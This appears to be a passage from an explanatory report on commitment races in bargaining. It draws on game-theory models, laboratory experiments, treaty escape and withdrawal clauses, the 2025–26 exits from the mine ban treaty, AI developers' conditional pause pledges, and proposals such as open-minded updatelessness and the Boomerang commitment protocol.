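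Muthoo proves that, under more general assumptions about the costs, the equilibrium is unique and a party's share always rises with its own marginal cost of backing down. According to *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), models like this one, in which parties choose whether to back down and know all the costs, typically have efficient outcomes, and commitment affects only who gets what.

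### The race to make retreat expensive

That efficiency depends on the costs already being in place. If each party can choose its own cost, each gains by raising it. The table shows A and B taking turns setting their costs. The last two columns show what they would get if they misjudged each other and both demanded 60.

| kA | kB | A's share in equilibrium | B's share in equilibrium | A's payoff if both demand 60 | B's payoff if both demand 60 |
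|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 25 | 50 |
| 7 | 3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 10 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

After four increases the parties are back at an even split, but a mistake that used to do no harm now leaves them with nothing. At these rates, each party would owe 70 in penalties for settling at 50, so neither would settle, and their revocable demands have become irrevocable in practice.

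In this race, the advantage goes to the party with the higher cost of backing down, whereas in the race Kokotajlo described, it goes to the party that commits first. A party that moves second can still overtake the first by choosing a higher cost. But once the costs are high enough to make retreat pointless, the party whose demand becomes known first wins.

Muthoo's result depends on the parties being able to negotiate a new division after their demands clash. Dutta examines the case where they can't, and each party must either stick to its demand or accept the other's terms. A's equilibrium share can then be anything from kA/(1 + kA + kB) to (1 + kA)/(1 + kA + kB) of the total.

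If both costs are 1, for example, A can get between 33.3 and 66.7. A more lopsided split can't last. If A demanded 80 and B accepted 20, B would do better to demand 50. B would then stick to its demand, because retreating would give it 20 minus a penalty of 30, a net loss of 10. A would give way, because retreating would give it 50 minus a penalty of 30, a net gain of 20.

Higher costs of backing down narrow the range of equilibrium divisions. If both parties' costs are 9, A gets between 47.4 and 52.6. As the costs grow without limit, only one equilibrium remains, with shares in the same ratio as the costs. If A's cost is always twice B's, A ends up with two thirds. Very high costs therefore solve the problem of multiple equilibria, but they favor whichever party made its own retreat more costly.

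*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) models bargaining that can go on indefinitely. The parties either agree immediately or make incompatible demands and wait until one makes a costly concession. Revocable commitments can therefore waste time and money even when nobody is stuck forever.

### What people do in the laboratory

People seem to escalate less than these models predict. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), responders in an ultimatum game could announce both a minimum acceptable offer and a cost they would pay for accepting less. Fewer than 40% chose a cost high enough to make the minimum fully credible. Those responders benefited, since proposers were more likely to give in and offer more.

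To test whether the others chose low costs to leave more room for agreement, Chen and colleagues told some responders the proposer's own minimum. The results suggested that this wasn't the reason.

Chlaß and Miettinen tested commitments that nobody could revoke, which made the penalty for backing down effectively infinite. Their 288 participants played 16 rounds, dividing 12 euros with a new partner each time. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Some pairs played an ordinary ultimatum game. In others, the responder could first commit to a minimum share, or both players could commit at the same time.

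If both players are self-interested, the responder should commit to 10 euros and the proposer should accept the remaining 2. Responders actually committed to 6.45 euros on average. When both sides could commit, almost all players eventually asked for 5 or 6 euros, so their demands rarely clashed.

By the last round, agreement was more likely than in the ultimatum game, by about 21 percentage points when only responders could commit and about 26 points when both could. Responders earned over 2 euros more than in the ultimatum game, while proposers earned about the same, so the responders' gains came from fewer breakdowns.

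Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity is one likely explanation. A player who commits to a greedy demand takes away the other's chance of a good outcome, and the other may retaliate even if that lowers their own payoff. An even split of the 12 euros was also an obvious focal point. Reciprocity and focal points may not restrain software agents dividing something less symmetrical, so the experiment is weak evidence that such agents could safely use irrevocable commitments.

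### What a designer can set

The designer's most direct choice is the size of the cost. Suppose A demands 60 and pays k units for each unit it concedes. A then prefers a share to a breakdown only if the share is above a floor of 60 × k/(1 + k). The table compares this floor with the outcome when two copies of the design meet and settle at 50 each.

| Cost per unit conceded (k) | Lowest share A would accept | Payoff to each of two copies |
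|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | 48 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 |

A penalty for backing down that is just large enough to stop an opponent from taking more than half is also just large enough to make bargaining between two copies break down. With a demand for 60, no value of k gives full protection without risking that breakdown.

Lowering the demand works better. If A demands 50 and sets k at 9, it never clashes with a copy of itself, and it still refuses any share below 45. Against an opponent who demands 60 with k at 1, A gets its 50, and the opponent gets 50 minus a penalty of 10. But if the opponent also sets k at 9, the penalties leave each of them with only 5. The design therefore still depends on the opponent not setting k too high.

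Who receives the penalty also matters. If A pays a third party, retreating destroys value for A and B together, which is why A's threat to hold out influences the settlement. If A pays B, the penalty only moves units between them. Suppose A demands 80 with k = 1, B faces no penalty, and they can negotiate a settlement as in Muthoo's model. The Nash solution gives A 65 units, of which A pays 15 to B, so both end up with 50. They would get the same split if A faced no penalty, whatever A demands and however high it sets k. If the parties can't renegotiate, the penalty can still stop A from retreating, so paying it to B is a remedy only when they can. Treaties and contracts also penalize retreat, and the next section examines how well those penalties work.

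A penalty that comes from an audience, such as voters or union members, is harder to set precisely. Neither party knows its size when making demands, and this uncertainty led to breakdowns in Crawford's model. A fixed, published penalty avoids this problem and is easier for the other side to check.

The reward for escalation disappears if both parties always face the same rate. When kA = kB, Muthoo's formula gives each party half, whether the rate is 1 or 100. An outside body could impose a common rate, and it should be low because a high one increases the penalty for mistakes. But each party would still gain by secretly adding to its own penalty. If the common rate is 1 and A makes a side bet that raises its own rate to 2, A's share rises from 50 to 60 percent.

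B can counter this without an outside body by committing to match whatever rate A chooses. A then gains nothing by raising its rate, because its share stays at 50. B has to learn of any side bet in time to match it before the two sides make their demands. If A raises its rate anyway, both face the higher penalties.

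## Escape and withdrawal clauses in treaties, contracts and company pledges

A penalty for backing down affects how two parties divide something while they are still bargaining. After they agree to a treaty or contract, one of them may find its obligations unexpectedly hard to keep. Without a lawful exit, that party must either bear the hardship or break the agreement. Negotiators therefore often write exits into the terms and try to prevent their overuse.

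### Suspension, withdrawal and excuse

An escape clause lets a party suspend an obligation in stated circumstances while remaining in the agreement, though the party usually has to give something up in return. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), let a country raise trade barriers again if imports were seriously injuring one of its industries. The country then had to compensate the exporting countries or accept equivalent retaliation.

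A withdrawal clause lets a party leave altogether. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, found that the most common kind requires only advance notice, sometimes after a minimum number of years. Few treaties require a departing state to give reasons. Arms control treaties often do, and most allow withdrawal only in particular circumstances. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, allowed a state to leave only if that state itself decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

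Commercial contracts also have escape clauses. A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event outside its control, such as a flood, prevents it from performing. A hardship clause obliges the parties to renegotiate if circumstances change drastically. Even without such clauses, a party can usually break a contract and pay damages, a practice some legal theorists defend as "efficient breach".

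Suppose A agrees to supply B with goods for 50 units. The goods are worth 60 to B and cost A 40 to make, and if A fails to deliver, it owes B's lost profit of 10 units. If A's costs rise to 80, delivering would lose A 30, so A pays the 10 instead and B is no worse off. If A's costs rise only to 55, delivering loses A 5, less than the 10 it would owe in damages, so A delivers. If A could withdraw without paying, it would refuse in both cases, even though in the second the goods are still worth more to B than they cost to make.

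An escape clause can limit its own use by requiring the party that invokes it to give something up or to prove that a specified event occurred. Requiring proof works best when neither party controls the event. The exception in "I demand 60 unless you have already committed to an incompatible demand" failed because the other party, B, could trigger it at will.

### Why escape should cost something, but not too much

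Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled the choice of price. Two countries first negotiate a penalty, k, for using the escape clause. They then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gains by protecting its own industry but both do better if neither does. The political pressure for protection changes unpredictably from one period to the next, and each government knows only its own current pressure. In every period, the game runs as follows:

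1. Each government works out what it would gain by protecting its industry now.
2. If the gain is smaller than k, it keeps its market open.
3. If the gain is larger than k, it can protect its industry, pay k in public, and return to cooperation in the next period. The other side does not retaliate, because it may want to use the clause itself one day.
4. It can also protect its industry without paying. Cooperation then ends for good.
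5. There is a critical price, K, at which a government under heavy pressure is indifferent between paying and leaving the agreement forever. If k is above K, it leaves.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the price of using an escape clause matters. Two countries each get 50 units a year if both keep their markets open. A country that protects its market gains 5 units in an ordinary year or 35 in a crisis, and the other country loses 40. Each country has an independent 10% chance of a crisis each year. Governments care half as much about each year as about the one before, so all future years together count as much as the present one. Counted this way, permanent cooperation is worth 100 units to each country, and having no agreement is worth 36.

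| Price of escape | What governments do | Value to each country |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | Cooperate until the first crisis, then the agreement collapses | 88.9 |
| Below 5 | Want to escape every year | No more than 36 |
| 10 | Escape only in a crisis, and the agreement survives | 97 |
| 25 | The same, but each escape wastes more | 94 |
| Above 28.6 | Refuse to pay in a crisis, and the agreement collapses | 88.9 |

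Without an escape clause, a government in crisis gains 35 by cheating and loses less than that when the agreement collapses, so it cheats. The agreement lasts about five years on average. If using an escape clause carries a penalty of 10, the government gains 25 by using it and the agreement survives. A penalty above 28.6 has the same effect as having no clause.

In this version the best penalty is just above 5, because pressure has only two levels and a higher penalty doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Rosendorff and Milner allow pressure to take many values, so raising the penalty discourages some escapes, and the best penalty balances that benefit against the loss from incurring it. If the penalty goes to the injured country instead of being wasted, payments cancel out on average and the agreement is worth 99 to each country.

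Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon had pointed out that states bargain harder over terms they expect to last, because they will be bound by them for longer. An escape clause makes the terms less permanent. And since neither side knows which of them will need the clause, neither can easily design it in its own favour.

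A government that uses an escape clause will pay without being forced, because paying keeps it in the agreement. An international institution only has to confirm the payment and tell the other members. This arrangement relies on those members accepting that a paid escape is not a betrayal, which is easier when the agreement states the price and the conditions.

The model treats the two countries as identical. Rosendorff and Milner note that a country better able to absorb shocks would want a higher price, so unequal parties would also disagree about the price. They also assume that crises in the two countries are independent, but say that linked crises would not change the main result. In the example above, if crises always strike both countries at once, the gain from a clause priced at 10 falls from about 8 units to under 4, partly because the agreement without a clause then lasts longer.

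Trade records fit the claim that states use burdensome exits less. Governments invoked Article XIX 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but they used antidumping rules more than 2,000 times after 1970. Those rules let a country tax imports sold below fair value without compensating anyone. Importing countries also pressed exporters to accept "voluntary" limits on their sales. The negotiators who created the WTO responded by banning those limits and removing the right to retaliate during the first three years of an escape.

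The greater burden of using escape clauses may not fully explain why American firms preferred antidumping petitions. Rosendorff and Milner cite work by Hansen and Prusa, who think firms preferred these petitions because they were more likely to succeed. Rosendorff and Milner reply that escape petitions failed more often because granting them was more burdensome for the government. The usage figures don't show which explanation is right.

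### How common exits are, and how often states use them

Exit terms are normal in international law. For *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) drew a random sample of UN-registered agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The book's chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016) reports that 19% have an escape clause and 70% have a withdrawal provision. Only 13 agreements, about 6% of the sample, have no escape clause, no withdrawal provision and no limit on their duration.

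States clearly think a commitment can be credible without being permanent. But the sample covers only what negotiators wrote, so it does not show that agreements with exit clauses worked better.

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. States had withdrawn at least once from only 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945. Helfer infers that a few treaties turn out badly for many of their members, who then leave as a group. Withdrawal was still more routine than lawyers had assumed, at about one every ten days after 1975. Some withdrawals were administrative, such as leaving an obsolete treaty or replacing it with a newer version. The count excludes threats to withdraw, which states sometimes use to win changes from the other members.

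Leaving out an exit clause does not reliably keep members in. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, although neither organisation's rules provided for withdrawal. Each returned within a few years and accepted the fiction that it had only stopped taking part. Some paid part of the dues for the period they were absent.

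Low withdrawal rates are hard to interpret because states choose which treaties to join. Suppose 100 states consider a treaty, and 40 of them are sure they will always want to comply. The other 60 each see a 10% chance that circumstances will make the treaty intolerable, and will join only if they can leave. Without an exit clause, 40 states join and none leaves. If the treaty has an exit clause, all 100 join and 6 leave on average, so it has more withdrawals but ends up with more than twice as many members. A treaty that requires almost nothing would also have few withdrawals, since nobody would need to leave.

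The same difficulty affects the claim that flexibility leads states to commit to more. In trade, a government that already plans to open its markets may first pass an antidumping law to reassure its industries. The law and low tariffs would then appear together even if the law had no effect on tariffs. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tried to account for this by modelling the choice to adopt such a law together with the choices it might influence. They found that joining the WTO makes states more likely to adopt antidumping laws. After correcting for this, they found that states with such laws were significantly more likely to join, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice.

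That is the best evidence here that an exit clause can deepen a commitment, although it covers only trade and depends on how well the statistical correction works. It also doesn't show that more flexibility is always better. *How States Ration Flexibility* (2011) reports that most WTO members could raise their tariffs significantly without breaking their obligations, and that some could more than double their protection overnight. It argues that states have to give something up both to obtain this freedom and to use it.

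### Leaving the mine ban before a war

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, allows a state to withdraw if it explains its reasons in full and gives six months' notice, but the state can't leave during an armed conflict in which it is involved. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) notes that the convention has no explicit clause allowing a state to suspend it.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia, which has never joined it. They said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025). The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June, as Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw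 from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) records, and left on 27 December. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

The notice period kept the Baltic states bound for about nine months after their ministers recommended withdrawal. This gave critics and neighbours time to respond, but nobody changed course. Lithuania planned to start producing mines in early 2026 in cooperation with Finland, according to Brussels Signal (2025).

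The bar on wartime exit made the commitment firmer once a war had begun but weaker before then, because it gave worried states a reason to leave while they still could. Suppose a state sees a 10% chance of a war in which mines would be worth 40 units to it, and it would lose 3 units of reputation by leaving the convention. If it could leave as soon as war broke out, it would wait, since there is a 90% chance that it would never need to leave. If it cannot leave during a war, waiting means a 10% chance of losing the 40 units, an average loss of 4. That is more than the 3 it would lose by leaving in peacetime, so it leaves before any war starts.

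This fails the timing test in an unusual way, by rewarding early exit instead of early commitment. The ministers' wish to keep their options open fits this reasoning but doesn't prove that the bar influenced them. They might have left anyway to build up stocks and train soldiers before a war.

Ukraine was already at war, so the bar on wartime withdrawal applied to it. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the convention does not allow suspension. Delval and Rogers think suspension may still be possible under general principles of international law. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports that the campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor documented new Ukrainian use and production of mines, including some dropped by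 drones.

The clause prevented Ukraine from lawfully withdrawing but not from using mines. Because Ukraine was still bound by the treaty, other members could object to that use on legal grounds, which they could not do if it had left.

The wider ban still has about 162 member states, and Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands joined in 2025 and 2026. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. That toll is little evidence of the withdrawals' effect, because the first withdrawal took effect only four days before the end of the year and the highest tolls were in Myanmar and Syria.

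An escape clause that let members lay mines whenever they were attacked might have kept the five states in, but it would have lifted the ban in the situation the ban was meant for. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a country escapes for a while and then returns to cooperation, and crises strike members separately. The five states all faced the same threat, and it had no obvious end. Mines can also kill long after the emergency that justified them, so the effects of a temporary suspension would have outlasted it.

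Poland raised another objection, that it was bound when Russia wasn't. UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* reports its view that observing humanitarian limits while Russia ignored them created a dangerous military imbalance.

### Pledges that depend on competitors

AI developers face the same objection when they promise to slow down. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new terms, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

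Anthropic argued that if one developer stops while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The title of a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, suggests a less sympathetic reading.

Suppose two developers each get 50 units if both pause and 30 if neither does. If only one pauses, it gets 10 and the other gets 60. A developer that promises to pause whatever happens gives its rival a reason to carry on and get 60 instead of 50. Promising to pause only if the rival does removes that reward, which helps protect the developer from exploitation.

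But a condition based on having a lead does little to restrain a close race. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both developers promise to pause only while they are at least six months ahead. If A is two months ahead, neither pauses. If A is eight months ahead, it can pause for two months before B closes the gap enough to release it. At most one developer can be bound at a time, and neither is bound when they are level, which is when each has most reason to cut corners. Each can then truthfully cite the other as its reason for continuing.

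A developer that decides for itself whether its lead is "significant" also resembles a state that decides for itself whether extraordinary events justify leaving a treaty. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, the developer faces almost no penalty for using the escape clause, apart from any damage to its reputation.

Matching pledges, such as "I will pause while you pause", avoid the problem of the close race because both developers can be bound at once. But they have two stable outcomes: both developers may pause, or both may carry on while waiting for the other. For the pause to begin, one developer has to pause first, or both have to be bound at the same moment. Pauses among larger groups are more fragile if one departure releases everyone. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of leaving, the chance that the pause holds is only 59%.

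Matching also requires each developer to know what the other is doing. In the example, a developer that secretly carries on while its rival pauses gets 60 instead of 50. If the rival has a chance d of finding out in time to resume, leaving both with 30, cheating yields 60 − 30d on average, which is less than 50 once d exceeds 1/3. A pledge to pause can become credible without a fine, as long as someone can inspect both companies.

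The pledges of September 2026 are a step towards that. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers admit embedded third-party evaluators, coordinate on the pace of progress, and work towards global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

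Because Anthropic did not wait for its competitors, OpenAI had something definite to match. A developer can admit evaluators without stopping work, so doing this alone is much less risky than pausing alone. For the same reason, admitting evaluators is weak evidence that either company would pause first. An evaluator can report that a developer has gone ahead, but a pledge to admit evaluators doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

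Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A developer can hold back for its own reasons, but if other developers' pledges depend on what Meta does, they need to know whether it will hold back again.

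Making a pledge conditional on rivals' conduct can steady it or let everyone drop it together, depending largely on what happens when the facts are unclear. If developers may carry on unless they can show that their rivals have paused, they can all carry on whenever no one is sure. Requiring them to pause until an independent evaluator confirms that a rival has gone ahead keeps the pledge in force, though a rival that admits no evaluators could then exploit them.

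A designer can reduce that risk by making the release partial. A developer might be free to match the specific step its rival has taken, such as training a larger model, while keeping its other safeguards. One developer's departure would then no longer release the others from everything they had promised. A developer using the exception could also have to announce it, publish the evidence, and resume the pause if the rival stops, which would discourage developers from using the exception too readily.

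## Delaying the moment at which a commitment binds

Escape clauses help a party that has already bound itself. A party can also delay binding itself and use the time to think or to find out whether its demand clashes with anyone else's. Kokotajlo attributes the worst commitments in a race to agents committing before they have thought enough. Delay therefore seems like a remedy, though the other side may not wait.

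### How thinking longer can cost a party its share

Suppose A can choose a fairness standard today or after a year's thought. A standard chosen today would clash with B's 30% of the time, and one chosen in a year would clash 10% of the time. If A gets nothing when the standards clash and half of the 100 units otherwise, A averages 35 units by choosing today and 45 by waiting.

During that year, however, A may learn that B has locked in a demand for 90. If A is a best responder, it will take the remaining 10. Waiting is then better for A only if the chance of learning this is below 2/7, or about 29%. The chance is much higher if B knows that A will deliberate and then adapt to whatever it finds, because B then has a strong reason to stop deliberating on the first day, lock in 90 and let A discover it.

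A commitment to deliberate therefore has to specify what a party thinks about and in what order, as well as for how long. In the discussion below his post, Kokotajlo suggested that an agent should keep reasoning in general but postpone thinking in detail about what its adversaries are likely to commit to. It would first study commitment races and cooperation in the abstract and adopt a bargaining policy with good properties, before looking at whom it was dealing with.

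In the example, A might spend the year settling on an even split enforced by graded acceptance. Demanding 90 would then earn B slightly less on average than an even split, so if B foresaw this, it would have no reason to hurry to commit. The policy protects A only if A binds itself to it before looking at B's demand. If A waits and then decides afresh, it will again take 10.

Another participant in the discussion compared this kind of ignorance to playing Chicken in a blindfold. If neither driver can see the other, neither gains by throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that a blindfold blocks only the wearer's view, and the other driver can still see who is wearing it. Putting it on is a way of committing to act on one's existing beliefs, in the hope that the other driver will notice and adapt.

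### Committing first and looking afterwards

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, takes a more optimistic view. It argues that the parties face little time pressure, because each only has to finish its commitment before it examines the other's and before its own reasoning grows too elaborate for the other to predict the result. Since neither has seen the other's demand, each has reason to pick one that is likely to be compatible.

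The parties may still guess slightly wrong, so the post adds a rule for small overlaps, similar to the penalty for unfair claims considered earlier. For example, if each party demands 51 out of 100, each leaves the other 49, then destroys half a unit of the other's share for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 51. Both end up with 47. The rule fails for large overlaps because each party loses 3 units for every unit by which each demand exceeds 50. Two demands for 60 leave 20 each, and two demands for 67 leave nothing.

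The author soon began to doubt the argument. A party still deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately, and so come under the opponent's influence. Days after publishing, the author also found what might be a fatal flaw. Suppose B adds an exception to its policy, yielding to any opponent that locked in a demand without knowing about the exception. Against a locked-in demand for 60, B then gets 40 instead of nothing. The exception can't give anyone a reason to make such demands, because it covers only opponents who didn't know about it.

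Adding the exception therefore seems only to benefit B, but if many parties add it, the largest shares go to those who bound themselves in ignorance, and stopping early becomes advantageous again. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* concludes only that the rule for overlaps might keep a small clash from becoming a disaster, which is a weaker claim than its title.

### Leaving the choice to a successor

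A designer who doubts their own judgement could leave the choice of bargaining policy to someone wiser. For AI, DiGiovanni recommends that people mostly leave this choice to more capable systems and concentrate on installing fallbacks against clashes before it is too late. Kokotajlo agrees, and points out that those systems could also postpone the choice.

The successors might not choose well. One critic noted that people often give in to empty threats and that governments negotiate with terrorists, so an AI that learned bargaining from people, or deferred to them, might be no better at it. Kokotajlo conceded the point for systems that defer to people, but thought systems that learn from people could in principle surpass them.

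Another suggestion was to commit now to a procedure. When the two parties met, they would agree on a shared description of their situation and then apply a standard such as the Nash bargaining solution. Either party could depart from this if the other gave reasons that convinced a "deliberation module", a separate part of the agent that only weighs arguments. Kokotajlo liked the idea, provided the module reasoned about focal points and general principles rather than about which choice would lead to the best outcome. A module that considered only outcomes would be convinced by the argument "I have already locked in 90". He still wanted stronger grounds for thinking the procedure safe, because several commitments that had once seemed good to him had turned out to be dangerous.

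A shared standard is easiest to agree on while neither side knows who will be stronger, and waiting for a successor also uses up that time. In one scenario in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, nobody makes any agreements before AI capabilities take off, one major power eventually pulls ahead, and the others find it is too late to negotiate.

### Revising a plan after discovering something new

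An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best before it observed anything, instead of choosing afresh as evidence comes in. This makes it hard to bully. If its plan is to refuse demands for 60, learning that someone has locked in that demand doesn't change the plan. But an early plan may leave out possibilities the agent had never thought of.

As a remedy, *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes an open-minded agent. When this agent conceives of a new possibility, it asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the outset, then switches to the plan that would have been best under those revised starting beliefs. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps its original plan.

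Macé and colleagues give the example of a game of Chicken in which A's opponent moves first but can perfectly predict A's plan. A gets 0 if the opponent swerves and A dares, −1 if A swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 in a crash. Most opponents adapt to A's plan, but some, whom they call "crazy", dare whatever A does. Let p be the probability that A's opponent is crazy.

| A's plan | Payoff against an opponent that adapts | Payoff against one that always dares | Average |
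|---|---|---|---|
| Never swerve | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if the opponent dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is the better plan if p is above 1/10. Now suppose A has never considered that an opponent might dare regardless. A expects every opponent to back down, so it plans never to swerve. Then the opponent dares, and A realises that such opponents exist. A closed-minded A sticks to its plan and crashes, while an open-minded A works out what p it should have started with and, if that is above 1/10, swerves and loses only 1.

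An opponent that adapts can exploit this. It foresees that daring will make A aware of the other kind of opponent, so it dares too, and A gets −1 where an A that never revised its plan would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can, in general, both avoid such exploitation and always follow the plan that is best according to its revised beliefs. They considered an agent that revises its plan only when doing so can't be exploited, but rejected it because it gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. In Chicken, that agent would go on daring even if it believed that half of all opponents would never swerve, and would get −5 on average.

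The same trade-off arises in the division of 100. Suppose B plans to refuse anything below 50 and A demands 60. The plan gets B 50 from parties that adapt to it and nothing from stubborn parties, which would have demanded 60 regardless. Giving in gets 40 from everyone. An open-minded B therefore gives in if it decides that it should have expected more than 1 in 5 parties to be stubborn. Graded acceptance raises this threshold considerably. If B accepts 40 with probability 0.82, it averages 32.8 from stubborn parties, and always giving in is better only if they make up more than 58% of the population.

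#### Does the race return?

In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Kokotajlo argued that agents would still race to commit first under the proposal, because they can influence what others become aware of. An agent that commits to something outrageous forces its victims to take that possibility seriously, and the victims then conclude that they should have planned to give in.

Macé and colleagues replied that the victims are no worse off than if they had known about such opponents from the start, since they would then have planned to give in anyway. Kokotajlo answered that the same is true of ordinary victims of threats, who would also have planned to give in if they had known about the threats in advance.

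He did think open-mindedness plausibly eases the problem. An opponent can change an open-minded agent's plan only by doing something the agent had never considered, whereas an ordinary best responder yields to any credible demand. If the agent has already considered a wide range of stubborn opponents, its plan is therefore hard to change. But agents also discover possibilities by reasoning, without observing anything, and Kokotajlo's original worry was partly about agents whose starting beliefs change in this way.

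Another critic thought the whole approach unnecessary, because A could assign some probability to opponents unlike any it had imagined and decide whether to commit on that basis. Macé and colleagues agreed that A should do this and that it would prevent some bad commitments. But A would still have to decide what to do once it discovered a specific kind of opponent that it had previously accounted for only through that general probability.

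The proposal depends heavily on how an agent reconstructs its starting beliefs, which Macé and colleagues leave open. An agent that gave every newly discovered type of opponent a probability of 1/2, an example they call unrealistic, would swerve for any opponent inventive enough to surprise it. They also don't settle when an open-minded agent would want to close its mind for good. It might do so because others may find a fixed plan easier to simulate, which would make the plan a more effective commitment. If so, open-mindedness fails the timing test, because the agent that closes its mind first gains.

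### A waiting period with a sealed decision

The Boomerang protocol builds the delay into the system on which parties make their commitments, so that no one who uses the system can skip it. The system might be a blockchain or a powerful international body. It has to establish when each party published its commitment, and committing there has to be easier or more credible than committing elsewhere. The protocol has four rules:

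1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period after publication. Nobody can shorten the period, because the parties would then race to end it.
2. A party can withdraw its commitment during that period. Before the period ends, it sends the system a sealed decision to keep or withdraw, and it opens the decision afterwards. (The seal is a cryptographic hash, which a later section explains.) Anyone who learns the decision early may cancel the commitment.
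3. A party may make its decision depend on the decision about another commitment, but only if that other commitment binds earlier than its own.
4. A party may allow an earlier commitment to depend on its own later one. The earlier party is free to refuse.

Under the second rule, if a party shows its opponent proof that it has decided not to withdraw, the opponent can cancel the commitment. This keeps the party from using its decision to frighten the opponent. Sealing a decision very quickly would also hint that the party doesn't intend to withdraw, so the protocol's author suggests a minimum wait before anyone can seal one.

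The author grants that a plain conditional commitment, "if I came second, I swerve", would be enough in a game as simple as Chicken. But to write one, a party must know in advance what others might commit to, so that it can define what coming second means. The protocol instead lets the parties examine each other's actual commitments and work out which ones clash. This matters most when many parties commit at about the same time or their actions have complicated effects.

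### Chicken with a second chance

In the author's example, both drivers get −100 if they crash. A driver who dares while the other swerves gets 10, and a driver who swerves hits a shrubbery and gets −20, whatever the other does. The drivers will reach each other in three minutes, and the tentative period lasts one minute.

One second into the race, A publishes a commitment to dare. B doesn't see it in time and publishes the same commitment a second later. In ordinary Chicken, these two commitments would make them crash. Here, each commitment binds a minute after it is published, A's at 1:01 and B's at 1:02. Shortly before these deadlines, A seals the decision "keep" and B seals "withdraw if A keeps". After the deadlines, both open their decisions. The system makes A's commitment binding and then releases B, so A gets 10 and B gets −20.

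B had three options. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B keeps | B withdraws | B withdraws if and only if A keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | −100, −100 | 10, −20 | 10, −20 |
| **A withdraws** | −20, 10 | −20, −20 | −20, 10 |

One choice weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. B's conditional decision weakly dominates both keeping and withdrawing. If A keeps its commitment, the conditional decision gives B −20, the same as withdrawing and 80 better than keeping. If A withdraws, the conditional decision gives B 10, the same as keeping and 30 better than withdrawing. If A expects B to decide conditionally, A's best response is to keep its commitment.

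A can also give way in equilibrium. Suppose A expects B to keep its commitment unconditionally. A then withdraws, since −20 is better than −100, and B gets 10 by keeping, which is the most it can get. This is also a Nash equilibrium, and it puts the driver who came second ahead. It disappears only if we assume that nobody makes a weakly dominated choice. A rational B might well avoid keeping unconditionally, because that would hurt B if A turned out to be brave, but the rules allow it.

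A may withdraw even if it isn't certain that B will be reckless. If A thinks that B will keep its commitment unconditionally with probability k and will otherwise choose the conditional decision, A expects 10 − 110k from keeping its own commitment and −20 from withdrawing. A therefore withdraws once k exceeds 3/11, or about 27%. The author expects the conditional decision to become a focal point, with everyone assuming that the first to publish gets to dare. That would lower k, but it is a prediction about how people or machines would use the protocol.

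### Bargaining before the deadline

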